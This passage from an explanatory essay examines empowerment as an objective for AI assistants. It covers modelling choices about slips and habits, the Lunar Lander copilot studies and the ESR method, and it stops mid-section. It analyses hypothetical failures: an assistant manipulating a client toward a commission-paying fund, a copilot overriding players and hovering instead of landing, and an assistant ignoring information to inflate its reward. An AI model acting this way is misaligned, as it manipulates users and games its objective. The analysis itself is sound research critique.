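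Software can also reintroduce the uniform distribution. Exact capacity takes a lot of computation, so programmers often estimate influence from *random rollouts*, in which a program simulates many sequences of randomly chosen actions and records where they end. If the program draws actions uniformly, it will tend to miss outcomes that need a particular sequence. A thousand random attempts at the keypad have about a 10% chance of including the right code, so about 90% of the time the program would find a single outcome and report 0 bits.

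Du and colleagues counted each distinct end state once in their grid world. This method is less vulnerable to this problem than measuring how much the end states vary, because it ignores how often each one occurs, but an outcome still has to occur at least once to be counted. In a small grid with few obstacles, random steps probably find most of the reachable squares, so the problem is unlikely to explain much of Du and colleagues' result. Random steps are less likely to complete a long procedure, and many of the things people want help with are long procedures.

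Jung and colleagues' reason for maximising, the lack of a default action distribution, is convincing for a robot whose controller nobody has written yet. But a person's habits, plans and preferences already produce an action distribution, which an assistant could at least try to estimate. Maximising over a person's actions ignores that distribution, so it needs some other defence.

### The scoring-device defence

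The best defence is that the maximising distribution is, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, "a device for scoring the state" and not a description of the person. For example, the right to vote has value even for someone who stays at home at every election, because they could vote if a candidate they cared about came along. A government that took the vote away from habitual non-voters would be taking something from them even though their behaviour would not change. Capacity would fall, but a measure that depended on how often people vote would stay the same, so an assistant using that measure would have no reason to protect options that someone seldom uses.

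*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) compares empowerment with *predictive information*, which measures how much information an agent's past observations give about its future ones. Unlike empowerment, predictive information depends on the policy that links what the agent senses to what it does. Someone who always presses button one always sees the same lamp, so their predictive information is zero, however many other buttons work.

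The defence also explains why it doesn't matter that nobody chooses actions according to the maximising distribution. A person who knows what they want, and which button gets it, has no reason to press buttons at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising input as a randomisation device, not a policy for pursuing goals. In their analysis, someone with $N$ possible goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of the channel, however large its capacity. A person with sixteen buttons and four possible goals needs 2 of the 4 available bits, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't regard the unused 2 bits as a flaw in the person's behaviour.

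This answers the objection that people *would* not choose actions in the way the maximisation assumes, but not the objection that they *could* not. A right to vote is of little use to someone who can't get to the polling station and has no postal vote, and the keypad is of little use to someone who doesn't know the code. If the maximising distribution gives some probability to an action the person couldn't select on purpose, the score counts an option they don't have.

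A score for someone's options also doesn't predict how much they will benefit from help. A city can reasonably ignore turnout when it decides who has the right to vote, but turnout becomes relevant if it has money for one more polling station and must choose where to put it. An assistant often faces the second sort of decision, because it can add only some options, and the person's errors and habits affect how much good each one does. The case for treating human actions as freely chosen inputs is therefore stronger for an assistant whose job is to avoid taking options away than for one that has to decide which options to add.

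### A persuasive assistant

The scoring device leaves out how people actually choose, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose a person chooses one of eight savings funds each month, with the help of an assistant. The person can pick any fund, and the choice determines where the money goes, so their empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. At first they choose each fund about equally often. The assistant then persuades them to pick the same fund every month from then on. Their empowerment is still 3 bits, because the assistant hasn't closed or hidden any fund and the person could still switch at any time.

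Empowerment is calculated by intervening on the person's action, which removes the influence of their will on it, so persuading them to choose the favoured fund leaves their empowerment at 3 bits. Blocking the other seven funds would reduce it to zero, even though the person's savings would go to the same place. Now suppose the assistant's other rewards include a commission on the favoured fund. Blocking and persuasion would earn the same commission, but only blocking would incur a penalty, equal to 3 bits multiplied by the weight on empowerment. The empowerment term therefore deters the assistant from using force but not persuasion.

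Capacity is 3 bits with either the honest adviser or the manipulator, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A defender of the measure could say that capacity should stay the same when an adviser changes what a client chooses, because good financial advisers do this without taking anything away. A measure that fell whenever a person became more predictable would penalise an adviser who helped a client find the best fund. This is a fair point about ordinary advice, but it doesn't address manipulation.

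Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suggest in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent may be manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes the person towards situations where their policy does very badly by their own reward function. This standard would not count the honest adviser as doing either, but it might count the commission-seeking assistant. To apply the standard, however, the assistant needs to know what the person wants and how they will act, and the empowerment objective was supposed to make both unnecessary.

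Some manipulation would still show up in the calculation. If the assistant convinced the person that the other seven funds had closed, an ability model that included the person's beliefs would show a loss, because someone can't deliberately choose a fund they think no longer exists. A model that listed only the buttons on the screen would not. Years of relying on the assistant might also leave the person unable to compare funds, and a model that tracked their skills could show that. But if only the person's wishes change, the calculation stays the same.

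The same limitation applies when the assistant helps someone. Suppose the person gambles away their savings every month, hates doing it, and stops with the assistant's help. The calculation treats them as always having been able to put the money into any of the eight funds, so their empowerment stays at 3 bits and the assistant gets no credit. A designer might reply that someone with a compulsion can't really choose to save, so the help did add options. That seems reasonable, but the designer can't establish it from the physical facts about the bank's website. They have to decide how strong an urge must be before it counts as an inability, which requires a view about how the person's choices come about.

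### An action that never occurs

In the savings example, the assistant knew which options the person had. Suppose instead that it has to infer them from the person's behaviour. A building has four exits, each onto a different street, and a resident leaves by one of them every evening. Over twenty evenings, the assistant sees the resident use the first three exits but never the fourth. If the resident can use all four, their empowerment is 2 bits. If they can't use the fourth, it is 1.58 bits, and letting someone stack boxes in front of that exit would not lower their empowerment.

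The assistant could treat this as a problem in probability. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the resident is able to use the fourth exit. Let $q$ be the probability that a resident who was able to use it would do so on any given evening. After $n$ evenings without seeing it happen, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{never used}) = \frac{(1-q)^n}{(1-q)^n + 1}$$

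If the assistant assumes that able residents use all four exits equally often, then $q$ is 1/4, and twenty evenings reduce the probability of ability from 50% to about 0.3%. If the fourth exit is an emergency exit and the assistant assumes that people use it on one evening in a thousand, the probability falls only to 49.5%. The observations and the starting belief are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the assistant assumes about how an able person behaves.

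The quantity $q$ is a very small behaviour model. An assistant that estimates ability from behaviour can't avoid having one, and if the model is unstated, the programmer has usually picked a default. Equal probabilities are the more damaging assumption in this example, even though they may look neutral, because they make the assistant treat the absence of an emergency as evidence that the resident can't get out.

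The resident's habits can also get into the score through a programming choice that nobody thinks of as a claim about people. The standard method for computing capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It begins with a trial distribution over actions and improves it step by step, according to

$$p_{k}(a) = \frac{1}{z_k}\, p_{k-1}(a)\, e^{d_{k-1}(a)}$$

Here $d_{k-1}(a)$ measures how far the outcomes of action $a$ differ from the average mix of outcomes, and $z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more probable at each step. But an action that starts at zero stays at zero, since each step only multiplies its probability. Salge and colleagues mention this restriction on the starting probabilities in a footnote. If a programmer started the algorithm from the resident's observed frequencies, the fourth exit would stay at zero, and the result would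 be 1.58 bits even if the model of the building was perfect. For a resident who had only ever used one exit, the result would be zero. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from equal probabilities, which are harmless here because the algorithm later replaces them.

### Ability, inclination and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a related result about people's preferences. In their setup, an observer watches what a person does and tries to learn the person's reward function, which is how much they value each action in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, along with the available actions and their effects, so that any remaining difficulty isn't due to a lack of data.

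A *planner* takes a reward function as input and produces a policy as output. It represents all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy, then the pair $(p, R)$ explains the person's behaviour when $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever its input. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

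The resident who never uses the fourth exit may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do every evening. They may want nothing in particular and follow a fixed routine. Or they may be perfectly anti-rational, loving the fourth exit but always choosing the worst available action. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and an assistant that can't tell which is right may serve the resident badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

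Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual way of choosing among many explanations, preferring the simpler ones, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three odd explanations, so all three are close to the simplest possible. And for any sensible explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner gives another that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite.

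Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is likely to be much longer than the odd ones, since it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is less secure, because they present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The results about program length also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. The theorem itself doesn't rely on the conjecture or on the choice of language.

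They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People evidently share such assumptions, because they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

Inferring ability also requires assumptions beyond the data. Any set of abilities that includes everything the resident has done, combined with an inclination never to use the rest, reproduces the record exactly. If the resident has used only the first exit, the record is therefore compatible with any empowerment from 0 to 2 bits. Preferring the simplest explanation is no safer here, since the simplest explanation may well be that the resident can do only what they have already done. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise a related shortcut in economics, where researchers infer what people want by assuming that they act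 rationally. They point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that the person wanted to fail. It also doesn't mean that the person was unable to reach it.

The theorem does not carry over, because it concerns reward functions and takes the available actions and their effects as given, which is exactly the knowledge that an empowerment-maximising assistant may lack. It also describes an ambiguity that observing more behaviour can't remove. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, contrasts preferences with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a scientist uses to predict things. But an assistant that believed the resident loved the fourth exit would behave differently from one that believed the resident was indifferent to it, even though both beliefs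 predict the same evenings.

Someone can usually test competing beliefs about a resident's abilities by asking the resident to try. In a fire drill, for example, the organisers learn that anyone who leaves through the emergency exit is able to use it, without needing to know that person's preferences. No comparable test exists for the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where even a perfect record of what someone does in every state would not show which reward function they have.

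In such tests, a successful attempt proves ability on that occasion, but a resident who stays indoors during the drill may be unable to use the stairs or may have decided to ignore the alarm. To conclude that they are unable, the organisers must assume that residents who can leave do leave when the alarm sounds. Paying residents to take part would make that assumption safer, provided they want the money. The drill may also change the ability it is supposed to measure by teaching people where the exit is. Some abilities are too risky to test, such as whether an employee could afford to resign. Even so, the assumption that people who can leave generally do so in a fire drill is much weaker than a general theory of how a resident's goals lead to actions, and the organisers can check it by asking the people who stayed inside.

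## Noisy, habitual and mistaken people

An assistant can know every action open to a person and what each one does, and still misjudge how much control the person has. People press the wrong button, misunderstand the controls, know only some of the commands, and take the same route every day. Capacity reflects some of these imperfections and ignores others, sometimes because of a choice the modeller made without noticing. The figures in the next four examples come from applying the formula to invented cases.

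### Slips

Suppose a panel has two buttons, each of which reliably lights its own lamp, and the person using it hits the wrong button 10% of the time. If the input to the channel is the button their finger lands on, their empowerment is 1 bit, because that button fully determines which lamp lights. If the input is the button they meant to press, the slip happens between input and outcome, so it counts as noise. With a slip rate of $\varepsilon$, capacity is then

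$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

| Chance of pressing the wrong button | Capacity from the intended press | Capacity from the executed press |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two columns describe the same person at the same panel and differ only in where the modeller draws the line between the person and the world. The command to a motor is an obvious place for a robot's channel to start, but a person's could start at the finger, the nerve signal that moves it, or the decision to press. Tsiokos put the slips in his ring world after the agent's choice, which is why more skilled agents scored higher.

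The choice affects what an assistant will do. Suppose larger buttons would cut the slip rate from 30% to 10%. An assistant that computes empowerment from the intended press would find a gain of 0.41 bits, while one that uses the executed press would find none. The second assistant would therefore leave the buttons alone if replacing them had any downside.

Ignoring slips is defensible when people can see their mistakes and undo them. If the person can see that the wrong lamp is on and press once more, a 10% slip rate leaves them with the wrong lamp only 1% of the time, and capacity from the intended press rises to 0.92 bits. Ignoring slips is also reasonable for a new user whose slips will disappear with practice, but not for someone with a permanent tremor or for a press that can't be undone. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a system for steering a robot jointly with its user, and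 notes that the input devices available to disabled users are often noisy. The controller receives the user's intention and the noise as a single signal, and has to filter out the noise while carrying out the intention.

To score the intended press, an assistant must therefore estimate the slip rate. It can do this without learning the person's goals, for example by asking them to press the left button a hundred times, but the estimate is still a model of the person's ability.

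### Someone who is always wrong

A person who presses the wrong button every time has a full bit of empowerment, even if the intended press is counted as the input, because mutual information measures how well the intention predicts the lamp, and here it does so perfectly. This makes sense in Shannon's setting, where a receiver who knows the signal is reversed can flip it back, but the person at the panel still gets the wrong lamp.

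Capacity can even fall when a person improves. Suppose a lesson would cut this person's error rate from 100% to 30%. They would get the lamp they want 70% of the time instead of never, but their capacity would fall from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would therefore have a reason not to give the lesson.

A full bit is the right score if the person will notice the mistake and adapt. People steering a boat with a tiller for the first time tend to push it the wrong way, but the boat responds immediately and consistently, so they can learn to push it the other way. In that respect, a consistent error is less serious than a random one. The score is wrong when feedback comes late or not at all. For example, someone who mixes up two medicine bottles every day would still get a full bit for control over which drug they take, even though they take the wrong one each time.

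### Commands the person doesn't know

Suppose a drawing program has eight commands, each with a different effect, and the user knows two of them. Capacity from commands to effects is 3 bits, but a user who sticks to the familiar commands has only 1 bit. (Pressing an unfamiliar key to see what happens would count as a third choice and bring the total to 1.58 bits.)

An assistant could teach this user two more commands or install eight new ones. Teaching would raise what the user can use from 1 bit to 2 and leave capacity at 3 bits. Installing new commands would raise capacity to 4 bits, but the user could still use only 1. An assistant that maximised capacity would install the new commands, even though the longer menu might make the familiar ones harder to find.

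Three bits may be a fair score over a long period if the program has a good help page, because looking up a command is then another step the user can take. The score is misleading if the user has to act within seconds or doesn't suspect that the other commands exist.

### Routes the person never takes

Suppose a woman can walk to work by four routes and always takes the canal path. If the calculation counts each route as a different outcome, her empowerment is 2 bits. The city then closes the canal path and opens five new routes, so she has eight routes and 3 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would support the change, although it removes the only route she uses.

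There is a case for the change, since she may have settled on the canal path without trying the others, and she would have needed an alternative if it had flooded. People also form new habits. But she may have dementia and be able to find her way only along a route she has walked for thirty years. The new routes then aren't really options, and an accurate ability model would show that she had lost her only route. Or she may take the canal path because her sister lives on it. In that case she can walk all eight routes, so the loss wouldn't show up in any ability model. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes habits and social norms in what a robot should assume about human behaviour.

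### Simulated pilots with built-in faults

Du and colleagues also tested imperfect users in Lunar Lander, the game from their 2020 study with real players. The player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which move from game to game. The copilot can change the player's inputs before they reach the craft. It can't see the flags, but it remembers the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues trained the baseline copilots with a reward for landing between the flags, and others with the same reward plus a bonus meant to approximate empowerment.

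Before recruiting people, they used four simulated pilots from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018):

- Noop does nothing.
- Laggy is a good pilot that repeats its last action with probability 0.85, to imitate slow reactions. It holds each choice for nearly seven frames on average, or about 0.13 seconds.
- Noisy is a good pilot that takes a wrong action with probability 0.3, like someone hitting the wrong key.
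- Sensor fires the side thrusters towards the flags but never uses the main thruster, so it indicates where it wants to go without being able to get there.

These are the percentages of successful landings:

| Pilot | No copilot | Baseline copilot | Copilot with empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

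For comparison, the pilot without faults landed 58.2% of the time on its own. Each figure with a copilot is for the best copilot that Du and colleagues tried with that pilot. They also chose the weight on the bonus after trying values from 0.00001 to 10, while the baseline had no such weight to tune, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the bonus a little.

The Noisy pilot is the best evidence that the bonus can help someone who makes mistakes. The baseline copilot made this pilot slightly worse, while the copilot with the bonus nearly tripled its success rate. This is probably because a slow, upright craft can still reach many places, which raises the bonus, and also gives the pilot time to recover from a wrong press. Having more options therefore goes together with surviving mistakes in this game, but not in the drawing program, where eight new commands do nothing to reduce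 the user's errors.

The bonus didn't help the Laggy pilot. The Sensor pilot did improve, but the copilot seems to have made little use of the pilot's inputs, which pointed towards the flags. With the bonus, the Sensor pilot landed 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a pilot that did nothing.

### What the set-up assumed about people

The bonus was the same proxy for empowerment used in the grid world, which takes less compute than empowerment itself. Here it was the variance of the craft's final positions over 10 random trajectories. The calculation uses no information about the pilot, so a given state earns the same bonus whether the pilot is slow, careless or excellent.

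Variance can also rank situations differently from capacity. Two equally likely landing spots 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres and give a pilot 1 bit, while eight equally likely spots in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 5.25 square metres and give 3 bits. Variance also includes differences caused by chance, so a gusty area could score well even though the pilot has less control there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere, but they show that it resembles the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum, with both highest when the pendulum is upright.

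Later work has also modelled people as behaving randomly. In the simulations of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), the assistant computes its user's empowerment on the assumption that a bystander moves at random. This assumption happened to be beneficial, because the assistant already expected the bystander to move around and so had no incentive to freeze them in place.

The copilot didn't know where the flags were, but during training it learned from the landing reward whether it had landed the craft in the right place. Du and colleagues say that a copilot with this kind of reward will implicitly try to infer the goal from the player's inputs. To do so, it has to learn a model of this player's behaviour, that is, how their inputs relate to where they want to land.

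Before a real person took over, each copilot trained with a simulated pilot called Laggy, a skilled player with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues had tested how well copilots transfer from one pilot to another. The Sensor pilot landed in 46% of games with a copilot that had trained with Sensor, but never landed with one that had trained with Laggy. Elsewhere in the paper, the Sensor pilot lands only 6% of the time with a copilot, so the contrast is more informative than the exact figure. The Laggy pilot performed about the same whichever pilot its copilot had trained with, and even when the copilot had trained with none. Training with a slow expert may therefore prepare a copilot poorly for someone who can only indicate a direction.

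### The study with twenty players

Du and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each played 25 practice games, then 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The copilots continued to learn during these 100 games. The order of the copilots varied between participants so that practice would not favour one of them. Participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the baseline copilot and 33% with the copilot that had the empowerment bonus. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

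This is a real improvement at a difficult game, although two in three landings still failed. The paper gives no success rate for participants playing alone, so it doesn't show how much either copilot helped. It also doesn't sort participants by the kind of mistake they made, so the higher average could come mostly from careless players, mostly from slow ones, or from everyone equally.

Du and colleagues also asked participants seven questions about their experience, answered on a seven-point scale. The average rating for having enough control over the craft was 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The p-value for this difference was 0.025, but correcting for the seven questions raised it to 0.175, which is not significant. Twenty people may be too few to establish a difference of about one point. After correction, the only significant result was that the copilot with the bonus did more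 to make parts of the task easier.

Even with the bonus, participants leaned towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful inputs, with an average of 4.5. Their comments suggested that it made the craft more stable but gave them less control over moving left and right. An objective meant to increase people's influence had therefore reduced one kind of influence, and most players were apparently happy to give that up for stability.

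If the weight on the empowerment bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. Landing means giving up the bonus, because a craft in the air can still reach many places and a landed one cannot. Du and colleagues acknowledge that too much emphasis on empowerment can prevent landing altogether. They used a weight of 0.001, which left the landing reward strong enough to bring the craft down.

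### Players who misjudge the game

None of the simulated pilots had false beliefs about the controls, but real players appear to. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), an earlier study of the same game, found that people often crashed and flew as if they underestimated gravity. Reddy and colleagues therefore assumed that players choose sensible actions for the game they imagine they are playing. They estimated this imagined game from each player's unassisted attempts and found that it ran more slowly than the real one.

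The assistant then replaces the player's input $a^h$ with the action whose real effect is closest to the effect the player expects:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a^h)\,\|\,T(\cdot \mid s, a')\big)$$

Here $T_\phi$ gives the next state in the imagined game, $T$ gives it in the real game, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

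Twelve people played with and without this help, and they landed more often and crashed less with it. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose significantly, from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant. The players themselves therefore noticed the difference between executed and intended actions.

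If such a correction only swaps which key does what, capacity stays the same, and an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to make the correction. Reddy and colleagues could make theirs because they had a detailed behaviour model and knew where players were trying to land while they fitted it. They also needed attempts at several landing sites, because with only one site, a belief that every key leads straight to the flags would explain anything a player did. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar ambiguity about preferences rather than beliefs about the controls.

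### Later copilots and real users

Copilots have since become much better at Lunar Lander. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) describes a copilot that shifts each input towards what an expert might have done, and reports a clear improvement for real players. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared that approach with a copilot that intervenes only some of the time. The eight participants landed in 14% of games when playing alone, 68.2% with the constantly active copilot, and 91.7% with the selective one. The controls differed from those in Du and colleagues' study, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 33%. The constantly active copilot also ran out of time in 13.8% of games, which almost never happened otherwise.

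The selective copilot intervenes only if its action $a_c$ is better than the player's action $a_p$ for every goal the player might have. For a finite set of goals $G$, it computes

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q(s, a_c \mid g) - Q(s, a_p \mid g)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward if an expert took over after that action, and it intervenes only when $A = 1$. This requires a set of possible goals and an expert, but neither a guess at the player's actual goal nor a model of the player. In simulation, it raised a noisy pilot's success rate from 21% to 83% and a laggy pilot's from 61% to 100%.

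This is stronger evidence than Du and colleagues' that a goal-agnostic assistant can help imperfect users, but the method doesn't maximise empowerment. The method also corrects only some mistakes. It stops a player from flipping the craft over, which is bad wherever they want to land. If a player steers left when they mean to go right, it usually does nothing, because steering left is correct for someone who wants to land on the left.

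Participants felt their inputs mattered about as much with the selective copilot as when they flew alone, and more than with the constantly active copilot. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found in a study of 24 people that giving a robot more autonomy reduced participants' sense of control. Success rates are therefore a poor measure of how much influence users feel they have.

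Some recent systems rely more explicitly on a model of the user. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) recommends helping very little while the user's goal is unclear and more as it becomes clearer. It includes a study of 12 people moving a cursor. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) estimates how limited the user's rationality is while they use the system, so that the robot can adjust its help.

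The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also relies on predicting behaviour. In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. The programmers accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they accepted from the assistant. The assistant's suggestions were about half as long, which may explain part of the difference.

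Mistakes can be predictable too. The researchers trained the assistant on attempted solutions to programming problems, including those that failed the tests. If a programmer habitually forgets to check for an empty list, an assistant that writes the predictable next lines may help them repeat the mistake faster.

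## Measuring influence under the person's real behaviour

Capacity ignores a person's habits. An assistant can instead measure how much information a person's actions carry about later states when the person chooses as they really do. Myers and colleagues call this quantity *effective empowerment* in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. For a human with policy $\pi_H$ and a robot with policy $\pi_R$, they define it as

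$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. The sum rewards the assistant for acting now so that the person has influence later. When the researchers trained an assistant to consider only the next step, it did far worse.

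The formula doesn't maximise over the person's actions, so each term is at most the capacity of the same channel. Myers and colleagues left out the maximisation partly for convenience, because an assistant can collect examples of what a person does but not of what a more capable version of that person would do.

### The customer who always orders tea

Suppose a café serves eight drinks, and customers always get the drink they order. Capacity is 3 bits. One customer orders tea 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other seven drinks. Since the order settles the outcome, the mutual information is just the uncertainty about what the customer will order:

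$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{7}\approx 0.11\text{ bits}$$

A customer who rolls an eight-sided die to choose a drink gets 3 bits. Both customers have the same menu and reliable service, but the tea drinker is probably happier with the results.

Now suppose the café stops serving tea, and the tea drinker, who has no second favourite, chooses among the other seven options with equal probability. Their capacity falls slightly, from 3 bits to 2.81, but their effective empowerment rises from 0.11 bits to 2.81. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have a reason to get rid of the tea. It would also have a reason to close the canal path that the woman in the earlier example always takes to work, as long as she then varied her route, even if the city opened no new ones.

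The score also depends on what the assistant can observe. If a customer always orders tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, an assistant with a clock can predict every order and computes 0 bits of influence. An assistant without a clock computes 1 bit if the customer visits equally often in the morning and the afternoon. An assistant that could choose what to observe might therefore raise its reward by ignoring the clock. Myers and colleagues mention this kind of risk among their method's limitations.

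Using effective empowerment instead of capacity also changes how persuasion is scored. Suppose a client uses eight savings funds equally, and an assistant persuades them to stick to one. Capacity stays at 3 bits, but effective empowerment falls to zero. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have a reason not to manipulate the client, but the same reason would count against helping the client find the best fund.

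### Helping with the options people use

The main argument for effective empowerment is that it directs help to the options a person uses. Myers and colleagues write that it helps people reach "the desired states, not all states". Suppose someone presses buttons one and two equally often and never touches the others. Button two is faulty and lights the first lamp half the time. Effective empowerment is then 0.31 bits, and repairing button two raises it to 1 bit. Repairing button four adds nothing, but an assistant that maximised capacity might spend its time on that repair.

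This is an advantage when someone has several favourite options and some of them work badly. But if they press only button one, and it works half the time, effective empowerment is zero both before and after a repair, because an action that never varies can't carry any information. So the assistant would have no reason to fix the only button this person uses.

People whose wishes change from day to day also score highly, provided that the assistant can't predict the changes. Helping such people get different things on different days is useful, so the measure doesn't reward only randomness. But the calculation can't distinguish these people from the customer with the die.

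### Average distance and greatest distance

Myers and colleagues also describe effective empowerment geometrically. Each action leads to its own probability distribution over later states. Weighting these distributions by how often the person takes each action gives an average distribution. The paper states that mutual information is the distance from this average to the *furthest* of the individual distributions. In fact, it is the average distance:

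$$I(a;s^+\mid s)=\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s^+\mid s,a)\,\|\,\rho(s^+\mid s)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of later states and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the distance between two distributions. In the café, tea is about 0.01 bits from the average and each of the other drinks is 9.45 bits away. The average distance is 0.11 bits. The greatest distance is more than three times the 3 bits that any customer could achieve, so it can't be the mutual information.

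The average and the maximum are equal only when every action the person uses is equally far from the average distribution and no unused action is further away. A policy achieves capacity under this same condition, so the paper's statement is true of a person who follows such a policy but not of people in general.

The error doesn't affect the algorithm, which estimates the average, but it makes Myers and colleagues' description of the assistant misleading. They say the assistant enlarges the range of futures the person can visit. An assistant can do that by opening a door the person never goes through, which increases capacity but leaves effective empowerment unchanged.

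### How ESR learns the measure

The algorithm is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It trains neural networks to turn situations into lists of numbers, known as representations, which summarise what is likely to happen next. There are three of them:

- $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ represents the current state together with the robot's action and the person's action.
- $\phi'(s,a^R)$ represents the current state and the robot's action, without the person's action.
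- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

The networks learn by matching. The algorithm takes $N$ moments from recorded interactions and pairs each with a later state from the same recording. It then adjusts the networks so that each moment's representation fits its own later state better than the other $N-1$. To score the fit, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives their inner product. If $x_i$ is the representation of a moment and $y_i$ that of its later state, training maximises

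$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right later state for a given moment, and the second rewards picking the right moment for a given later state. This objective is *contrastive* because the networks learn by telling true pairs from false ones. The algorithm applies it once with $\phi$ and once with $\phi'$.

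After enough training, the inner product of $\phi$ and $\psi$ shows how much likelier the later state is given the current state and both actions than it is in general. The inner product of $\phi'$ and $\psi$ shows the same without the person's action. Both are logarithms, so subtracting one from the other gives a ratio of probabilities, which ESR uses as the assistant's reward:

$$r=(\phi-\phi')^\top\psi(s^+)=\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}+\text{constant}$$

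The average of this reward is the mutual information, apart from the constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In the café, the assistant would earn about 0.01 bits whenever the tea drinker ordered tea and got it, and 9.45 bits whenever they ordered coffee and got it. ESR alternates between improving the three representations and improving the assistant's policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

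### What "without assuming a human model" leaves in

Myers and colleagues say that ESR assumes no human model, which is true in the sense that nobody has to write down a theory of the person. The mutual information is well defined whether the person is pursuing a reward, following a habit or acting at random.

ESR does need the person's behaviour, however. The first input to the algorithm is a human policy. The algorithm doesn't need to know the policy's probabilities, but it has to interact with someone who follows the policy and record their actions. The denominator of the reward then averages over those actions:

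$$P(s^+\mid s,a^R)=\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s)\,P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)$$

$\phi'$ has to reflect how often the person takes each action. The numerator also depends on the person's behaviour, because $s^+$ may be many steps ahead and the person keeps acting in the meantime. ESR therefore learns a behaviour model from data and stores it in the networks, where it is hard to read.

A learned model is often better than an assumed one because it can pick up quirks that a programmer wouldn't think of. But it is based only on the people in the data, so it may not fit a new user. ESR also learns what a person's actions lead to only from the actions they take, so its model of their abilities leaves out options they have never used, such as an emergency exit.

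Myers and colleagues acknowledge several of these demands. The assistant must observe the person's actions, which may be difficult in practice, and it learns by trial and error while interacting with the person. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant have the same information about the world. That assumption would fail for a first-time visitor who doesn't know where the library is.

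### A theorem about one kind of person

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that is meant to show when effective empowerment helps people get what they want. For this, they do assume a model of the person. They suppose that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, i.e. chooses better options more often but not always:

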